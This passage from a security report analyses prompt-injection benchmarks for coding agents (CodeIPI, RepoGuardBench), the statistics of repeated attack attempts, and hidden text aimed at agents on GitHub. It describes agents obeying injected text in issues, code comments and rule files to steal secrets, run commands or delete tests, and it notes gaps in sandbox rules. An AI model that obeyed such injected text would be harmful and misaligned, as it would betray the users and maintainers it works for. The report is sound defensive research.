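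The attacker has one of three goals, and each has its own detector. To detect data theft, the test puts fake secrets in the container and searches the agent's output for them. To detect whether the agent ran the attacker's command, the scorer searches its tool calls for a marker unique to each task. To detect lasting changes, the scorer compares file fingerprints from before and after the run, which reveals changes to files such as the list of packages to install. The container has no network access, but an attempt to send data still counts as a success for the attacker.

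A task counts as correct only if the agent fixed the bug and resisted any attack:

| Model | Attacks resisted | Bugs fixed | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 85.7% | 44.4% | 40.0% |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 73.3% | 62.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.6% | 100% | 75.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.1% | 91.1% | 88.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.6% | 100% | 91.1% |

GPT-4o mini resisted 30 attacks, more than Sonnet 4, but fixed fewer than half of the bugs. The totals imply that it failed to fix the bug in at least 12 of the runs where it resisted. It may therefore have resisted some attacks only because it didn't get far enough to do what the attacker wanted. This wouldn't show up in the refusal rate, because none of the models refused any of the ten harmless tasks.

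An unfixed bug and a stolen password lower the combined score equally, so a developer should look at all three columns.

Sonnet 4 followed the injected instruction, fully or in part, in 11 of the 20 tasks that used issue text or code comments, and in none of the 15 that used the other two channels. Inspect Evals suggests this is because the agent has to read text close to the bug more carefully. It also says that issue text and code comments remain the most effective channels against newer models, but the evidence is thin. Sonnet 4.6 followed only four instructions, one through each channel, and GPT-4.1 followed only one.

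Warnings were very rare. Across the four larger models, the agent pointed out the injection in one of 140 attacked runs.

CodeIPI's results have several other limits. The models are old, and all ran with a prompt that warned against injections, so the results don't show how they would do without that warning. There are also too few tasks to separate models with close scores. The results date from 9 April 2026, five days before Inspect Evals corrected the detector for stolen data to check tool output as well. Fifteen of the 35 attacks aimed to steal data, so the published resistance rates may be too high.

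### RepoGuardBench

*RepoGuardBench*, the benchmark for small open-weight models, has 80 synthetic tasks that each need a change to one source file and 14 hand-picked tasks that involve several Python files. The attacker's text can be in a README, an issue, a code comment, a test log or a rule file, and the attacks have five inert goals. The main experiment had 2,340 runs with four sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder and eight lightweight defences.

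Larger models were easier to attack:

| Model size, in billions of parameters | Runs in which the model attempted the unsafe action |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0% |
| 3 | 22% |
| 7 | 58% |
| 14 | 83% |

The number of unsafe actions that succeeded rose as well. The smallest model's perfect result probably doesn't come from better judgement. A model that struggles to follow instructions will also struggle to follow an attacker's, so its score should be read alongside its resolved rate. The trend shouldn't be extended to the largest commercial models, because in CodeIPI both companies' newer models fixed at least as many bugs as the older ones and resisted more attacks. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between capability and resistance across 13 models, which could have been due to chance.

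Code comments and rule files were the most dangerous channels. A strict sandbox reduced completed attacks to 2.1%, and in most of the remaining attacks, a rule file led the agent to delete tests. The sandbox allowed or blocked each action based on the file's location. Agents have good reasons to edit files in the test folder, but a location-based rule that allows useful edits there also allows an agent to delete a test that would have caught a bug.

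None of the five main defences was clearly better than the others at preserving repairs, but this does not show that they are equally good. The 2,340 runs cover only some of the possible combinations. If they were spread evenly, each pairing of model and defence would have about 73 runs, and a measured rate near 50% could be off by 11 points in either direction.

### No successes in 35 runs

Suppose an agent resists all 35 attacks in a test like CodeIPI. If each attack had succeeded with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* runs would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

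*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 35 runs this limit is 8.2%, so an agent with a perfect score could still follow about one attack in 12. For a single channel with ten tasks, the limit is 26%. A tester needs about 300 runs without a successful attack to bring it below 1%. For the 200 failed attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 that VentureBeat reported, the same formula gives a limit of 1.5%.

These limits are too low if the runs aren't independent. If the 35 runs are seven attacks repeated five times each, and every repeat gives the same result as the first, the test contains only seven separate results and the limit rises to 35%. The translated and reformatted attacks in IssueTrojanBench behaved much like such repeats. The limits also apply only to attacks similar to those in the test, so a newly invented attack could succeed more often.

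Small rates matter because attackers can try again. With a 1% chance per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

Independence fails here too, usually in the defender's favour. Suppose that one task in 100 is always vulnerable and the other 99 never are. The average success rate is still 1%, but an attacker who makes 100 attempts on one randomly chosen task has only a 1% chance of success. Real agents fall somewhere between these two cases. The figures below come from CAISI, The Decoder and Schneier, and the last column shows what independence would predict from the rate for one attempt:

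| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 80% in 25 | almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% in 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% in 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 | 3% |

For Opus 4.5, the formula's estimate is nearly right for ten attempts but far too high for 100, because by then most of the attacks that can work have already worked and the rest keep failing. Testers should therefore measure the success rate over repeated attempts directly instead of calculating it from the rate for a single attempt.

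Attackers who learn can have the opposite effect on the result, because their later attempts are better than their first. In the competition, successes against several models began to rise faster after 4,000 to 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants had found a method that worked and reused it. Opus 4.5's overall rate was only 0.5%, but participants eventually broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios. They could see the whole conversation before writing their attacks, which a stranger on GitHub normally can't.

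### Hidden text on GitHub and false alarms

Nakibly and Babo's search of GitHub, which they last updated in November 2026, shows what a detector would face outside a benchmark. They confirmed 2,281 items with hidden text meant for AI agents, and very few of these were hostile:

| Purpose of the hidden text | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Projects directing their own agents | 1,519 | 67% |
| Steering what an agent writes, such as the language of its reviews | 374 | 16% |
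| Restricting agents, such as keeping them out of a section meant for people | 345 | 15% |
| Attacks | 43 | 2% |

In one of the projects in the first row, several agents look for work in the same list of issues. An agent that wants an issue posts a hidden claim, waits eight seconds and rereads the thread. The agent that claimed it first gets the issue. Between June and September 2026, messages like these, which projects use to direct their own agents, rose from 1.9 to 10.1 per million new issues and pull requests.

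Even a perfect detector of hidden text meant for AI agents would therefore be a poor detector of attacks, since 98% of its alarms would be false. Real detectors also have to search a much larger amount of hidden text that has nothing to do with AI. A detector that catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless items would probably make no mistakes on CodeIPI's 35 attacks and 10 harmless tasks. But on the 4.9 million GitHub items with hidden text, it would catch about 43 attacks and raise about 49,000 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in 1,150 would be real.

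Nakibly and Babo's classifier did better than this, though most of its attack labels were wrong too. In 101 cases, it labeled a project's instructions to its own agents as an attack, because both tend to be phrased as commands.

The share of alarms that are real depends on the project. Attackers favoured the repositories of a few large companies, so maintainers there have more reason to take an alarm seriously. The harm from a false alarm depends on how the agent responds. If it mentions the suspicious comment and continues, the maintainer loses a moment, but if it stops working, the bug remains unfixed.

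Ten harmless tasks are too few to measure how often an agent refuses harmless work. No refusals in ten runs is compatible with a true refusal rate of 26%, and showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 runs without a refusal. The tasks should also include harmless text that looks like an attack, such as security reports that quote one, template instructions and messages between a project's own agents.

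Such messages would make a demanding matched test, in which a tester posts the same message once from the project's own account and once from a stranger's. The agent should act on the first and ignore the second, and a detector that reads only the text can't get both right. Nakibly and Babo found 47 such messages that recorded an approval or a skipped check, and anyone who can comment on an issue could post the same text. They didn't see any attacker copy a project's real messages, and they didn't check whether the agents and scripts that read the messages verify the author.
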